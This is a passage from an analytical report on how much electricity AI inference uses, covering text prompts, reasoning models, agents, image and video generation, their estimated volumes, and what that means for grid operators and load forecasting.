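They chose a median because a small share of prompts, such as those with very long outputs, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and would pull up the average. That makes sense for describing a typical user, but the grid has to supply the energy for every prompt. If 99 prompts in 100 used 0.24 Wh and the other used 24 Wh, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be about 0.48 Wh, and the service would need about twice as much electricity as an estimate based on the median.

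Other recent figures for ordinary prompts are close to Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query in June 2025 but didn't explain what the figure included or how the company measured it. The Microsoft study estimates a median of 0.31 Wh for the largest models under realistic conditions, with the middle half of its results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. An often-cited 2023 estimate was around 3 Wh, but it assumed older chips and a larger model than later analysts think ChatGPT used.

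In July 2026 Ostrovsky put the energy for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 Wh. This includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which Google's figure leaves out, so the difference between the two doesn't show that chatbots became less efficient after 2025. A figure without development energy is also more suitable for a utility adding up the load of sites that serve requests, because the electricity for development may have been used at another site months earlier.

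### Reasoning models and agents

Much of the extra energy that reasoning models use goes to generating extra tokens. Chung and colleagues compared ordinary conversation with graduate-level science questions that the models reasoned through before answering. The science questions took an average of 4,625 joules of chip energy (1.3 Wh), against 184 joules (0.05 Wh) for conversation. That is 25 times as much energy for about ten times as many tokens.

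Tests of Qwen 3 32B, a model that can work with or without reasoning, help to explain the gap:

energy per answer = energy per token × number of tokens

In conversation, the model used 95 joules per answer, or 0.151 joules for each of 627 tokens. With reasoning on, it used about 2,190 joules per answer, or 0.312 joules for each of 7,035 tokens. Long answers need more cache space, so the chip could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512, and its power was divided among fewer answers.

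The Microsoft study found a smaller but still large increase. Its median rises from 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer to 3.91 Wh for a 5,000-token one, according to Mytton's *Energy use of AI inference*. Energy grows 13-fold while the number of tokens grows 17-fold, so energy per token falls slightly, whereas Chung and colleagues found that it doubled. In both studies, reasoning uses at least ten times as much energy as ordinary chat.

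Spencer and Singh extend the comparison to agents in their 2026 report for the IEA. Their figures cover only the chips:

| Task | Chip energy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text, medium-sized model | 0.05 Wh |
| Ordinary text, large model | 0.31 Wh |
| Agent task, without reasoning | 1.14 Wh |
| Reasoning, medium-sized model | 7.6 Wh |
| Agent task, with reasoning | 50 Wh |

AI Energy Score measured the text and reasoning figures. It tested 40 open models and found that reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average (Fortune, 2025). The medium-sized model in the table, a slimmed-down version of DeepSeek's R1, is an extreme case. It used 50 Wh per thousand prompts with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on, about 150 times as much.

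The agent figures are estimates. Spencer and Singh assumed a moderate task in which the agent calls the model four to six times in a row, and scaled up the measured energy of the same DeepSeek model. They present the results as orders of magnitude because agents vary widely. The 50 Wh figure is based on a benchmark that runs one request at a time, so a busy service might use much less for the same task. But it counts only the energy used by the chips. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, doubles it to 100 Wh to include the rest of the data centre. By her calculation, someone who gave an agent 24 such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, or about 7% of an average American's electricity use.

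Some text requests may therefore use as much energy as a video. A company that moves its customers from chat to agents could raise its energy use per request a hundredfold without offering images or video.

### Images

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it gradually over many steps until a picture remains. The energy per image depends on how many steps the model runs and how much computation each step takes.

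In *The Hidden Cost of an Image*, Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues (2025) ran 17 open image models on a workstation with one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They made more than 9,000 measurements of the combined energy use of the card, processor and memory. The median for each model ranged from 0.086 Wh to 4.08 Wh per image. The lowest median was about a third of the energy of Google's median text prompt, and the highest was 17 times as much. Google's figure, however, also includes cooling and idle machines.

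Increasing image resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels on each side, which quadruples the number of pixels, multiplied energy use by 1.3 to 4.7, depending on the model. Prompt length made no significant difference. In another test, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium used about 1,141 joules of chip energy (0.32 Wh) to generate a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, according to *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of earlier measurements.

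A model's size is a poor guide to its energy use. Chung and colleagues found a 20-fold range among image models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters used more energy than another with 8.1 billion. They attribute this largely to the number of steps, which was 50 for the small model and 28 for the large one. Iyengar and Han (2025), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, tested four image models on three kinds of chip and found that the chip's calculation speed limits how fast the models run, so the number of calculations predicts energy use well.

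Quantization, a common way to save memory by storing a model's internal numbers with fewer digits, unexpectedly increased the energy use of most of the models Bertazzini and colleagues tested. Chung and colleagues found that a low-precision format made language models use up to 56% more energy when they handled only 8 to 16 requests at a time, because the chip had to convert numbers between formats and had too little work to benefit from faster arithmetic. With 65 or more requests at a time, the format usually saved energy. A laboratory test on one image at a time can therefore mislead researchers about which techniques would save energy in a large service.

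Giving a chatbot images or video as input also increases the energy it uses to produce a text answer. Chung and colleagues found that images raised the energy per token by a factor of 1.1 to 5.2, and video by a factor of 1.3 to 15. With a small model, the accelerator was idle much of the time while the server's ordinary processor prepared the files.

### Why video takes so much more

Video generators also work by diffusion, but they must remove noise from all frames together so that objects and movement stay consistent. In *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025) calculated how much computation this requires and tested their calculations on WAN2.1, a family of open video models. They focused on the version with 1.3 billion parameters, then the most downloaded video generator on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

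WAN2.1 first converts the prompt into numbers that guide the process. It then creates random noise in a compressed form of the video, which it divides into tokens. Each token covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels over about four frames:

tokens = (1 + frames ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16)

At each step, a large neural network estimates the noise and the model removes part of it. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and the model uses the difference to follow the prompt more closely. After the last step, a decoder turns the compressed video into full frames. Converting the prompt and decoding the frames add little to the total energy.

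Inside the network, some of the work deals with each token separately, so it doubles when the number of tokens doubles. Another part, called self-attention, compares every token with every other. Twice as many tokens make four times as many pairs. The energy is therefore approximately

energy ≈ steps × (a × tokens + b × tokens²)

where a and b are constants for a given model and chip. The number of steps only multiplies the total, so halving the steps halves the energy. With enough tokens, the squared term dominates. Doubling the height, the width or the number of frames then nearly quadruples the energy, and doubling both height and width multiplies it by up to 16.

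WAN2.1's default clip has 81 frames of 720 by 1,280 pixels and lasts 5.4 seconds at 15 frames a second. It has 76,500 tokens, and comparing them in pairs accounts for about 84% of the network's calculations. A still image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, divided into squares of the same size, would have 4,096 tokens, and the comparisons would account for about a fifth of the calculations. This probably explains why the energy needed to generate an image often rises much less steeply with resolution than the energy needed for a video.

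The formula can also be used to estimate energy in watt-hours. The default clip takes 50 steps and about 183 quadrillion calculations in total. An H100 can in theory do 989 trillion calculations a second, but Delavande and colleagues found that it achieved about 46% of that. At that speed, the clip would take 406 seconds. The chip draws close to its maximum of 700 W throughout, so the estimate is 79 Wh. They measured 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh.

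That steady draw is well above the 40–60% of maximum power that a chip usually uses to generate text, so a site that switched its chips from chat to video would draw more power even without adding equipment.

### Doubling the length of a clip

Suppose a user asks for 10.8 seconds instead of 5.4, at the same resolution and frame rate. The number of frames rises from 81 to 162, and the number of tokens from 76,500 to 149,400, or 1.95 times as many. The work that deals with tokens separately also grows by a factor of 1.95, and the work of comparing them by 1.95², or 3.81. Weighting each by its share of the original total gives

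0.16 × 1.95 + 0.84 × 3.81 ≈ 3.5

Doubling the length of a 5.4-second clip to 10.8 seconds would raise the chip energy from 79 Wh to about 277 Wh. Delavande and colleagues' simpler rule, that doubling the length quadruples the energy, would give 315 Wh. Generating two separate 5.4-second clips would use only 158 Wh, but nothing would keep the scene consistent between them.

Their tests went up to 100 frames, so the longer clip is an extrapolation. They varied the resolution from 256 by 256 to 3,520 by 1,980 pixels, the length from 4 to 100 frames and the number of steps from 1 to 200, and ran each setting five times after two warm-up runs. Within those ranges, the predictions were close to the measured energy, with average errors of 11.6% when they varied the resolution, 6.6% for length and 1.9% for steps. At very high resolutions the model used slightly less energy than predicted, probably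 because larger jobs kept the chip more fully occupied.

These errors are probably slightly smaller than an independent test would show, because the researchers set the 46% efficiency figure using the same experiments. The measurements are better evidence for the shape of the relationship than for how well it would predict the energy use of a new model on a new chip. The square rule also depends on the model comparing every token with every other. Energy would rise less steeply with length if a company made its model compare each token only with nearby ones.

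### Measurements of open video models

Delavande and colleagues also tested six other open models with their default settings, on 50 prompts each. The totals below cover the chip, processor and memory, but not cooling or idle machines. The final column divides the energy by the clip's length.

| Model | Steps | Frame size | Length | Energy per clip | Energy per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
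| AnimateDiff | 4 | 512 × 512 | 1.6 s | 0.14 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 40 | 512 × 704 | 5.0 s | 3.7 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 6.1 s | 9.7 Wh | 1.6 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 50 | 480 × 720 | 6.1 s | 25 Wh | 4.1 Wh |
| Mochi-1 | 64 | 480 × 848 | 2.8 s | 52 Wh | 19 Wh |
| WAN2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 50 | 720 × 1,280 | 5.4 s | 90 Wh | 17 Wh |
| WAN2.1, 14 billion parameters | 50 | 720 × 1,280 | 5.4 s | 415 Wh | 77 Wh |

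The largest figure in the table is nearly 3,000 times the smallest. Clip length explains little of this, since LTX-Video and the smaller WAN2.1 both make clips of about five seconds but their energy use differs 25-fold. Much of the difference comes from frame size, the number of steps and the model's design. Delavande and colleagues did not compare the quality of the videos, so the table cannot show whether the models that use less energy would satisfy the same users.

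Chung and colleagues' newer measurements cover a similar range, from 26 kilojoules to 1.16 megajoules of chip energy per clip, or 7 to 322 Wh. The highest figure was for HunyuanVideo, which made 129 frames at 720p (about 1,280 by 720 pixels). That was four times as much as the 14-billion-parameter WAN2.1 used at 480 by 832 pixels, so WAN2.1 took roughly 80 Wh. Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh of chip energy for the same WAN2.1 model at 720 by 1,280, about 4.5 times as much. The larger frame has 2.3 times as many pixels, so energy would rise by a factor of 5.3 if it grew with the square of the pixel count. The agreement is encouraging, although the two teams used different chips and possibly clips of different lengths.

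*Toward Sustainable Generative AI* cites a much higher figure from an earlier experiment by Sasha Luccioni, a co-author of the WAN2.1 study. A five-second clip from CogVideoX took 3.4 megajoules, or 944 Wh, of chip energy, which is 44 times the 21.6 Wh that her later study found for CogVideoX-5B. The experiments probably used different versions or settings. Chung and colleagues tested a later version, CogVideoX 1.5, at 768 by 1,360 pixels, and it used more energy than the large WAN2.1 model did at the smaller frame size. Energy per clip depends on the resolution, length and number of steps as well as the model.

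An energy estimate for a whole project can change with the figure used for each clip. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (June 2026), a review paid for by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, discusses a one-minute Coca-Cola advertisement whose creators said they had generated 70,000 clips. One analyst estimated that this took 70 MWh, or 1,000 Wh per clip. At the 90 Wh per clip that Delavande and colleagues measured for the smaller WAN2.1 model, the total would be 6.3 MWh. Both estimates depend on assumptions about the clips, because neither the energy used nor the settings are public.

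Carbon Trust's review concludes that a five-second video probably needs about a hundred times as much energy as a simple text query. Its own analysis builds on the WAN2.1 study, so it isn't independent confirmation of the 90 Wh figure. The analysis adds estimates for training the model and manufacturing the equipment, giving a total of 50 to 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 5.4-second clip generated using US grid electricity. Most of that range comes from disagreement about how much of the training to attribute to each clip.

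### Commercial systems and the comparison with text

None of these measurements covers the best-known video services. Carbon Trust found that the leading developers do not disclose the energy used to train their video models or generate clips. It asked all of them for data or methods and received no substantive response. OpenAI had published no figure for Sora and Google none for Veo, although both have given figures for text.

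An estimate of about 110 Wh for an eight-second clip is plausible because it falls within the range of the open models, but no company has confirmed it. At that figure, one clip would use as much energy as about 460 text prompts at Google's median of 0.24 Wh. A service generating 1,000 such clips a second would draw 396 MW on average, compared with 0.86 MW for one answering 1,000 text prompts a second.

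The ratio of video to text energy is very rough, mainly because the video's energy use is uncertain. At the rates in the table, an eight-second video would take about 6 Wh with LTX-Video, as much as 24 text prompts, and about 615 Wh with the larger WAN2.1, as much as 2,600 prompts. Those figures assume that energy rises in proportion to video length. If it rises faster, as it does with WAN2.1, both the energy and the ratios would be higher.

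The text figure is also uncertain. Delavande and colleagues compared their 90 Wh clip with an older average of 0.047 Wh for generating text, which put video at about 2,000 times the energy of text. Dividing the same 90 Wh by Google's figure gives about 380. The 110 Wh clip would take 28 times the energy of a reasoning model's answer at 3.91 Wh, and about twice that of an agent task at 50 Wh of chip energy.

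The figures also cover different things. Google's text figure comes from a busy commercial service and includes the energy used by idle machines and cooling. Delavande and colleagues measured one server making one clip at a time with publicly available software. Including idle machines and cooling would raise the video figure, by about a fifth if the proportions matched Google's, while better software would lower it. Commercial systems such as Veo also generate sound, and nobody has published a measurement of the energy this adds.

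Even the number of calculations is an unreliable guide to how much more energy a video takes than a text answer. The default WAN2.1 clip needs roughly 1,800 times the 100 trillion calculations that Ostrovsky gives for an ordinary chatbot answer, but only about 380 times the energy of Google's median prompt. Part of the reason is probably that a chip generating text often waits for data, which adds to the energy per calculation.

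### How quickly requests are getting cheaper

The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google's figure for the median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, which implies that a prompt took about 8 Wh a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier.

Part of the 33-fold drop came from smaller models, which Google trains using the outputs of its larger ones, so it does not mean that the same model became 33 times more efficient. If a company starts answering most prompts with a small model, the median can fall sharply even if the large model uses as much energy as before. The drop still reduces demand on the grid, provided that users don't send more or harder requests.

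New chips have reduced energy use less for video than for text. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 with the older H100 at the same limits on response time and found median energy savings of 35% for language models, 15% for images and 4% for video. Grouping requests also saves a great deal of energy for text, but it saves less for video because generating a single video already keeps a chip almost fully occupied.

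Savings for video will therefore have to come mostly from doing fewer calculations. Delavande and colleagues point to two techniques reported by WAN2.1's developers. Reusing results from one step to the next speeds up generation by a factor of up to 1.62, and lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of about 1.27. If the two gains combined fully and energy use fell in proportion to time, the 90 Wh clip would need about 44 Wh.

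A newer method, described in *Accelerating Video Diffusion via Training-Free Trajectory Routing* (September 2026), does slightly better. It cut the energy used by the noise-removing steps by about 45–60% without retraining the models, measured on a single A100, an older NVIDIA chip. On Cosmos 3, it saved nearly 60%, or 35 Wh per video, which implies a drop from about 59 Wh to 24 Wh. On models already trained to finish in very few steps, it saved just over 1 Wh per video, so those models must have used only about 2 Wh before, far less than most models in the table.

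A provider could easily use up such savings by offering higher resolution. By the WAN2.1 formula, going from 720p to 1080p (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) multiplies the energy by about 4.6. Even with a 60% cut in energy per clip, a 1080p clip would still use over 80% more energy than the original 720p clip.

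## What changed once the public could make images and video

Even if one clip uses hundreds of times the energy of a text answer, video will noticeably affect the grid only if people make a great many clips. Image and video tools could have changed the load in three ways. They could have raised the energy per request, and the larger total would mainly affect how much capacity utilities have to plan for. Launches of popular tools could have caused sudden surges in use, which would cause ramps in demand. The tools could also have kept chips closer to full power than text does, which would make an existing site draw more power.

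### From the first image generators to the end of Sora

Image generation reached the general public in 2022 with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. It became far more popular in March 2025, when OpenAI built an image generator into ChatGPT. More than 130 million people used it to make over 700 million images in the first week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025).

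OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora, in February 2024 but did not open it to the public until December, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI to discontinue Sora app as Disney exits partnership*. By then the Chinese services Vidu, Kling and MiniMax were already running, and Google and xAI followed with large services in 2025.

OpenAI relaunched Sora in autumn 2025 with a new model and a phone app for sharing clips. The app passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had, but by January 2026 it had dropped out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States (Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*). On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would close the service. The website and app stopped on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the version for other companies' software to end on 24 September (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*).

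OpenAI gave no reason at first. A spokesperson then told CBS News that the company was ending Sora "as we focus and compute demand grows," and that the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*). Axios reported that Sora was using significant computing power while all the leading AI companies were short of it (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). It also reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to support video in ChatGPT and turned towards business products (*OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026). OpenAI therefore gave a shortage of computing power as part of its reason, but did not mention electricity.

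### How many clips people make

Few video companies publish regular counts. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) combined figures that six companies had disclosed with their own measurements of two services. They recorded every video on Sora's public feed for 54 days and read the counter on the homepage of HeyGen, another video service, about every five minutes from March to June 2026.

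| Service | Basis for the estimate | Clips a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, to February 2026, divided by four | 3.8 billion |
| Veo in Flow (Google) | 275 million in five months of 2025 | 660 million |
| Higgsfield | Company total for January to June 2026 | 560 million |
| MiniMax | Over 600 million in about 17 months | 430 million |
| Kling | About 30 million a month in late 2025 | 360 million |
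| Vidu | Over 400 million in about 18 months | 267 million |
| HeyGen | Measured, 304,000 a day | 111 million |
| Sora | Measured, 61,000 public clips a day | 22 million |

These add up to about 6.2 billion clips a year. Some clips may be counted twice, because Higgsfield and HeyGen also offer other companies' models. But ByteDance publishes no count for its Seedance model, and several of the figures date from 2025. To allow for missing services, Coignion and colleagues used a range of 6.2 to 9.5 billion for 2026, with a median of 7.16 billion, or about 20 million a day.

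The biggest uncertainty is how to count xAI's clips. Grok Imagine makes about four versions of a video for each prompt, and the study counts them as one. That makes sense for counting finished videos but not for estimating energy use, because chips have to generate every version and the study's energy figure is for a single clip. Counting every version would add 11.4 billion clips a year and raise the total to about 51 million a day.

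At 110 Wh each, Sora's 61,000 clips a day would need only about 0.3 MW on average, which is surprisingly low for a service that was reportedly using significant computing power. The count leaves out private clips and those made through other companies' software, and it covers only the service's last months, after its popularity had faded. Some of the computing power may also have gone to research.

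### What the clips add up to

Ten million clips a day at 110 Wh each would use 1.1 GWh a day:

10 million × 110 Wh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 46 MW

For comparison, 2.5 billion text prompts a day at Google's median of 0.24 Wh would need

2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh ÷ 24 hours = 25 MW

The clips would draw nearly twice as much power as the prompts, although there would be 250 times as many prompts. But the clips would account for only 0.08% of the average of about 55 GW that the world's data centres drew in 2025, and the prompts for 0.05%.

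The newer counts make the video load larger, but still small:

| Assumption | Clips a day | Energy per clip | Average power | Share of 55 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example | 10 million | 110 Wh | 46 MW | 0.08% |
| Median volume for 2026 | 20 million | 110 Wh | 90 MW | 0.16% |
| Every Grok version counted | 51 million | 110 Wh | 233 MW | 0.42% |
| The same, with a much heavier model | 51 million | 415 Wh | 877 MW | 1.6% |

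The last row is almost certainly too high because it is based on the energy use of the larger WAN2.1 model at 720p, whereas 80% of the clips on Sora's feed were 480p and 76% lasted five seconds.

Coignion and colleagues estimate that text-to-video services will use 724 GWh in 2026, an average of 83 MW, with a likely range of 54 to 133 MW. They start with 24.4 Wh of chip energy for a typical clip, far below 110 Wh because most clips are short and low-resolution. Adding the energy for idle chips, the rest of the site and training new models brings this to about 100 Wh per clip. Training makes up a third of the total and is the least certain part, because the researchers had to scale up their estimate from a few small open models. Without training, the average would be about 55 MW.

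They call their estimate a lower bound. It leaves out sound, the editing of existing footage, talking avatars and the power needed to deliver videos to viewers.

Images probably add less, though the volume figures are older. OpenAI reported 700 million images in a week, or 100 million a day. At the 0.32 Wh of chip energy per image that *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* gives for one diffusion model, they would need about 1.3 MW. At 4.08 Wh, the highest median that Bertazzini and colleagues measured, they would need 17 MW. Both estimates may be wrong for ChatGPT because its image generator differs from typical diffusion models. It predicts each part of a picture from the parts it has already made, much as a language model writes text (*New Image Generator for OpenAI API*).

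A small share of the world total could still be a large load for one utility. xAI's 41.5 million clips a day would need about 190 MW at 110 Wh each, or about 84 MW at the lower chip energy of 24.4 Wh, doubled to cover the rest of the site. xAI has not said where it generates the clips, but if most came from one campus, the local grid would be supplying as much power as a large factory uses.

### Surges at launch

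ChatGPT's image tool caused a surge in use. Sam Altman said the service gained a million users in one hour, after taking five days to reach its first million in 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Orosz (2025) writes in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* that the load was far higher than OpenAI had prepared for, but that the launch passed without a major outage. BGR's *Why Did ChatGPT Go Down This Week?* reports that Altman acknowledged some downtime and suggested that OpenAI needed more infrastructure.

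OpenAI limited how much free users could generate, and Altman warned that a lack of capacity could delay other products, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. These limits also help explain why power use need not rise as much as requests do. Once a company's installed chips are busy, extra requests have to wait or fail. Suppose a group of servers can draw 20 MW and is drawing 12 MW when a new tool launches. Its load can rise by at most 8 MW, even if requests grow tenfold. If the company takes chips from other work to serve the new tool, the site's total load may hardly change.

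The image load is also probably too small to cause a serious ramp. Even if the highest estimate of 17 MW had appeared within an hour, demand across all of OpenAI's sites would have risen by less than 0.3 MW a minute, which one fast gas turbine could easily match.

Use of video services also swings widely after launch. Coignion and colleagues found that Sora's average number of clips per hour was 62% of its average in the five busiest hours, while HeyGen's was 46%. At 110 Wh a clip, HeyGen's load would rise from an average of 1.4 MW to 3.0 MW in its busiest hours. Part of the difference may come from growth or decline in use over the weeks of measurement rather than from a daily cycle, and hourly counts cannot show how quickly the load changed within an hour.

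A successful launch probably matters more to a grid later, if the company responds by ordering more chips and a larger connection.

### Chips closer to full power

There is better evidence that generating images and video makes chips draw more power than generating text does. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, measured 40 models on two generations of NVIDIA chips. Diffusion models drew close to the chip's maximum unless they handled only a few requests at a time, while text models usually drew much less. In the most extreme case, a small code-writing model used less than a quarter of the energy it would have used at full power.

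Delavande and colleagues measured how much energy and time seven video models used per clip. Dividing energy by time gives an average power of 590–692 W for six of the models, on a chip with a 700 W limit. The same calculation gives about 1,170 W for the seventh, LTX-Video, which is impossible on that chip, so its reported energy or time is probably wrong.

How much this differs from text depends on how busy the text service is:

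| Work | Average chip power | Share of the 700 W maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text, lightly loaded or with short answers | 147–292 W | 21–42% |
| Writing text, many requests at once | up to about 600 W | 86% |
| Generating video | 590–692 W | 84–99% |

The lowest figures come from *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), which tested requests singly and in groups, with answers of up to about 1,000 tokens. Its software also left the chip briefly idle between calculations. The figure for a busy text service comes from *The 1/W Law* (2026), whose power model fits measurements of an H100 handling up to 256 requests at once.

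If a company moved 10,000 chips from a lightly used text service to video generation, their combined power might rise from about 2 MW to 6.5 MW. If the text service had been very busy, their power might rise from 6 MW to no more than 6.9 MW. Video therefore adds the most load at sites where the chips were underused. If the utility sized the connection for every chip running at its rated power, the site's average demand will rise but its permitted maximum will not.

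A chip's power use still varies while it generates a video. The ML.ENERGY researchers recorded 25 short peaks as one model worked through its 25 noise-removing steps. Power then fell while the model turned the result into frames, and dropped steeply as the chip copied the finished video to the server's main memory. As with other inference, these drops should mostly cancel out across a site.

### A clip can wait longer than a chat

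On a hot evening, when power demand is high, a video is easier to delay than a conversation, which weakens the claim that these tools made inference harder on the grid. A chatbot's user reads the answer as it appears, but an image or video is useful only once it is complete. When Chung and colleagues compared chips in 2026, they set limits of 100 to 1,000 seconds for generating a video, 10 to 60 seconds for an image, and 50 to 250 milliseconds between tokens of text.

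Users of open video models already wait a long time. A single H100 takes nearly seven minutes to make a default clip with the smaller WAN2.1 model and 31 minutes with the larger one, according to Delavande and colleagues. Someone who expects to wait seven minutes may accept ten, particularly at a lower price.

Commercial services that compete on speed have less room to delay videos. They can split one video across several chips to finish it sooner, and people sharing clips on a social app may lose interest if they have to wait. Even so, if a company had to cut its power use for 15 minutes, delaying video requests would cause much less disruption than delaying chat.

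### Reasoning and agents as a source of growth

The IEA lists video alongside reasoning and agents as new uses of AI that can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text, but it does not say how much each contributes.

Long reasoning answers could plausibly add about as much load as video generation. If a fifth of the 2.5 billion daily prompts in the earlier example needed such answers at 3.91 Wh each, and the rest stayed at 0.24 Wh, the text load would rise from 25 MW to about 101 MW. That increase of 76 MW would be close to the 83 MW estimated for all text-to-video services, including training.

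It would take fewer agent tasks to match the whole video estimate, about 20 million a day at Ritchie's figure of 100 Wh for a demanding task. Fewer than a million people could reach that total by each giving an agent 24 tasks a day. The energy per task is a rough estimate, and the IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, so nobody can be sure whether agents have overtaken video. But businesses can run agents all day without anyone typing a prompt, so 20 million tasks a day seems a low threshold.

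Google's figures show how fast other uses have grown. Its AI products processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. The total does not separate growth due to agents from growth due to longer prompts or more users. Energy use will have grown much more slowly because each token now takes less energy to process.

Video also seems too small to explain much of the recent growth in AI's electricity use. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 50 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. The estimate for all text-to-video services in 2026 is 0.7 TWh, or about 1.4% of that increase. Counting every version of xAI's clips at 110 Wh gives 2 TWh, or 4%.

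Closing a video service, as happened with Sora, may not reduce a site's power use much. When chips are scarce, the company can give them to other customers or to research, so the site keeps drawing power, perhaps a little less if the new work is text. Similarly, a new video service may displace other work rather than add to it until the company can install more chips.

### What grid records show

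None of the load data from PJM, Dominion or NERC described above shows an effect of image or video generation. A meter records a site's total electricity demand, not what its chips are generating. Coignion and colleagues say the breakdown of AI's footprint by type of use "remains invisible." They had to build their estimate from company counts, and they cite no grid operator's load data.

The effect would be hard to find in regional data anyway. If every text-to-video service in the world had been running in PJM's area on the morning of 22 July 2026, their estimated 83 MW of demand would have been less than 0.1% of the region's load. Video generation would be easier to detect at a single site, but someone would have to compare the meter readings with the company's record of requests.

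### How large video could become

The present load is small enough that forecasts depend almost entirely on future growth. Coignion and colleagues modelled three paths to 2030, which can be compared with the 950 TWh that the IEA expects all data centres to use that year:

| Scenario for 2030 | Clips a year | Electricity | Share of 950 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and quality of clips stay at 2026 levels | 7.2 billion | 0.4 TWh | 0.05% |
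| Reference scenario | 92 billion | 54 TWh | 5.6% |
| Mass adoption | 430 billion | 250 TWh | 26% |

In the reference scenario, the number of clips grows about 13-fold but electricity use grows 74-fold, because people also ask for longer and sharper videos. Chip energy for an average clip rises from 24.4 to 214 Wh despite better hardware and software. The scenario is meant to illustrate mass adoption, not forecast it.

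The projections' efficiency assumptions could be wrong in either direction. One assumption is that a B200 chip generates video 2.27 times as fast as an H100. At the chips' rated power of 1,000 and 700 W, that implies an energy saving of about 37% per clip, but Chung and colleagues measured a median saving of only 4%. A saving that small would make the projections too low.

These projections could be much too high because the model assumes software will cut the energy per clip by only about 10% a year, far slower than the recent fall in energy per AI task that the IEA reports. Video will probably improve more slowly than text, but if software halved the energy per clip each year from 2026 to 2030, the chips would use about 20 Wh for the reference scenario's average clip rather than 214 Wh. That is slightly less than in 2026, even with the longer and sharper videos.

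## Whether planners can predict serving load

A grid operator choosing which power plants to start tomorrow can probably use yesterday's load curve as a fair guide to demand from a site that serves users. A utility deciding whether to build a power line has a much harder task, because it can't know how many people will be using AI when the line opens, or for what. In Texas, an even larger unknown is how many of the proposed data centres will be built.

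### The daily and weekly cycle

Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, analysed a log of 6.1 billion requests that one commercial platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC), especially on weekdays, and lower overnight and at weekends. That cycle lasted all year, even as total volume and the most popular models changed.

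The busy hours correspond to roughly 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. in Texas in summer. A utility elsewhere would see the same rise and fall at a different local time, because the cycle depends on the users' location rather than the servers'. Planners therefore need to know where a site's users live to forecast the hour of its peak.

Request rates also fluctuate over periods much shorter than a day. *DualScale* (2026) measured this variation in a seven-day log from Microsoft's Azure cloud, averaging the request rate over windows from a tenth of a second to nearly three hours. The normalised variance was 1.4 for the shortest windows and still about 0.7 for windows of 17 minutes or more. About half the variation therefore came from slow changes such as the daily cycle, which a day-ahead forecast has to capture. The remaining fluctuations were too brief to affect an hourly schedule.

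Large batches of requests can also disturb the pattern. According to *Shift Parallelism* (2025), people and agents usually send requests one or a few at a time, whereas a customer processing the text in a database may submit thousands or millions at once. Unless the provider queues such a batch, one customer could raise the load at an hour when it normally falls.

Request counts alone aren't enough to forecast power. Nixon and colleagues found that requests to one DeepSeek model stayed roughly steady over two months, while the platform cut the number of running copies as the number of tokens processed fell.

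This platform is also small, averaging about 194 requests a second, which would need less than 0.2 MW at Google's median energy per prompt. Many of its users chat and role-play with openly available models, and they may be active at different hours from a business service's customers. Nixon and colleagues describe the cycle but don't test a forecast, so their log supports the claim that serving load follows a regular pattern without showing how large the typical forecast error would be.

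Forecasting errors may be largest on days of peak demand. On 22 July 2026, when hot weather pushed Texas to a record peak, demand ran well above the forecast into the early evening, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*. Large customers there usually cut their use when they expect a summer peak, so forecasters have to predict those decisions as well as the weather and the demand from computing.

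### Building a load profile from server measurements

A site that hasn't opened has no meter readings to forecast from, but Wilkins and colleagues developed a way to construct a load profile from measurements of individual servers. They ran seven language models on servers with eight A100 or H100 chips, at average rates from one request every eight seconds to four requests per second, and recorded the chips' power draw every quarter of a second.

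For each combination of model and hardware, the readings clustered around 8 to 12 power levels, from idle to full load. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the level from the number of requests in progress and the latest change in that number. When that number rises, prefill has usually begun on new prompts.

To simulate a planned site, someone supplies a schedule of requests, with the length of each prompt and answer. The software estimates when each request will start and finish, the network predicts a power level for each quarter-second, and the program draws a plausible reading at that level. It repeats this for every server and adds up the results:

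site power = overhead × sum over all servers of (chip power + 1 kW)

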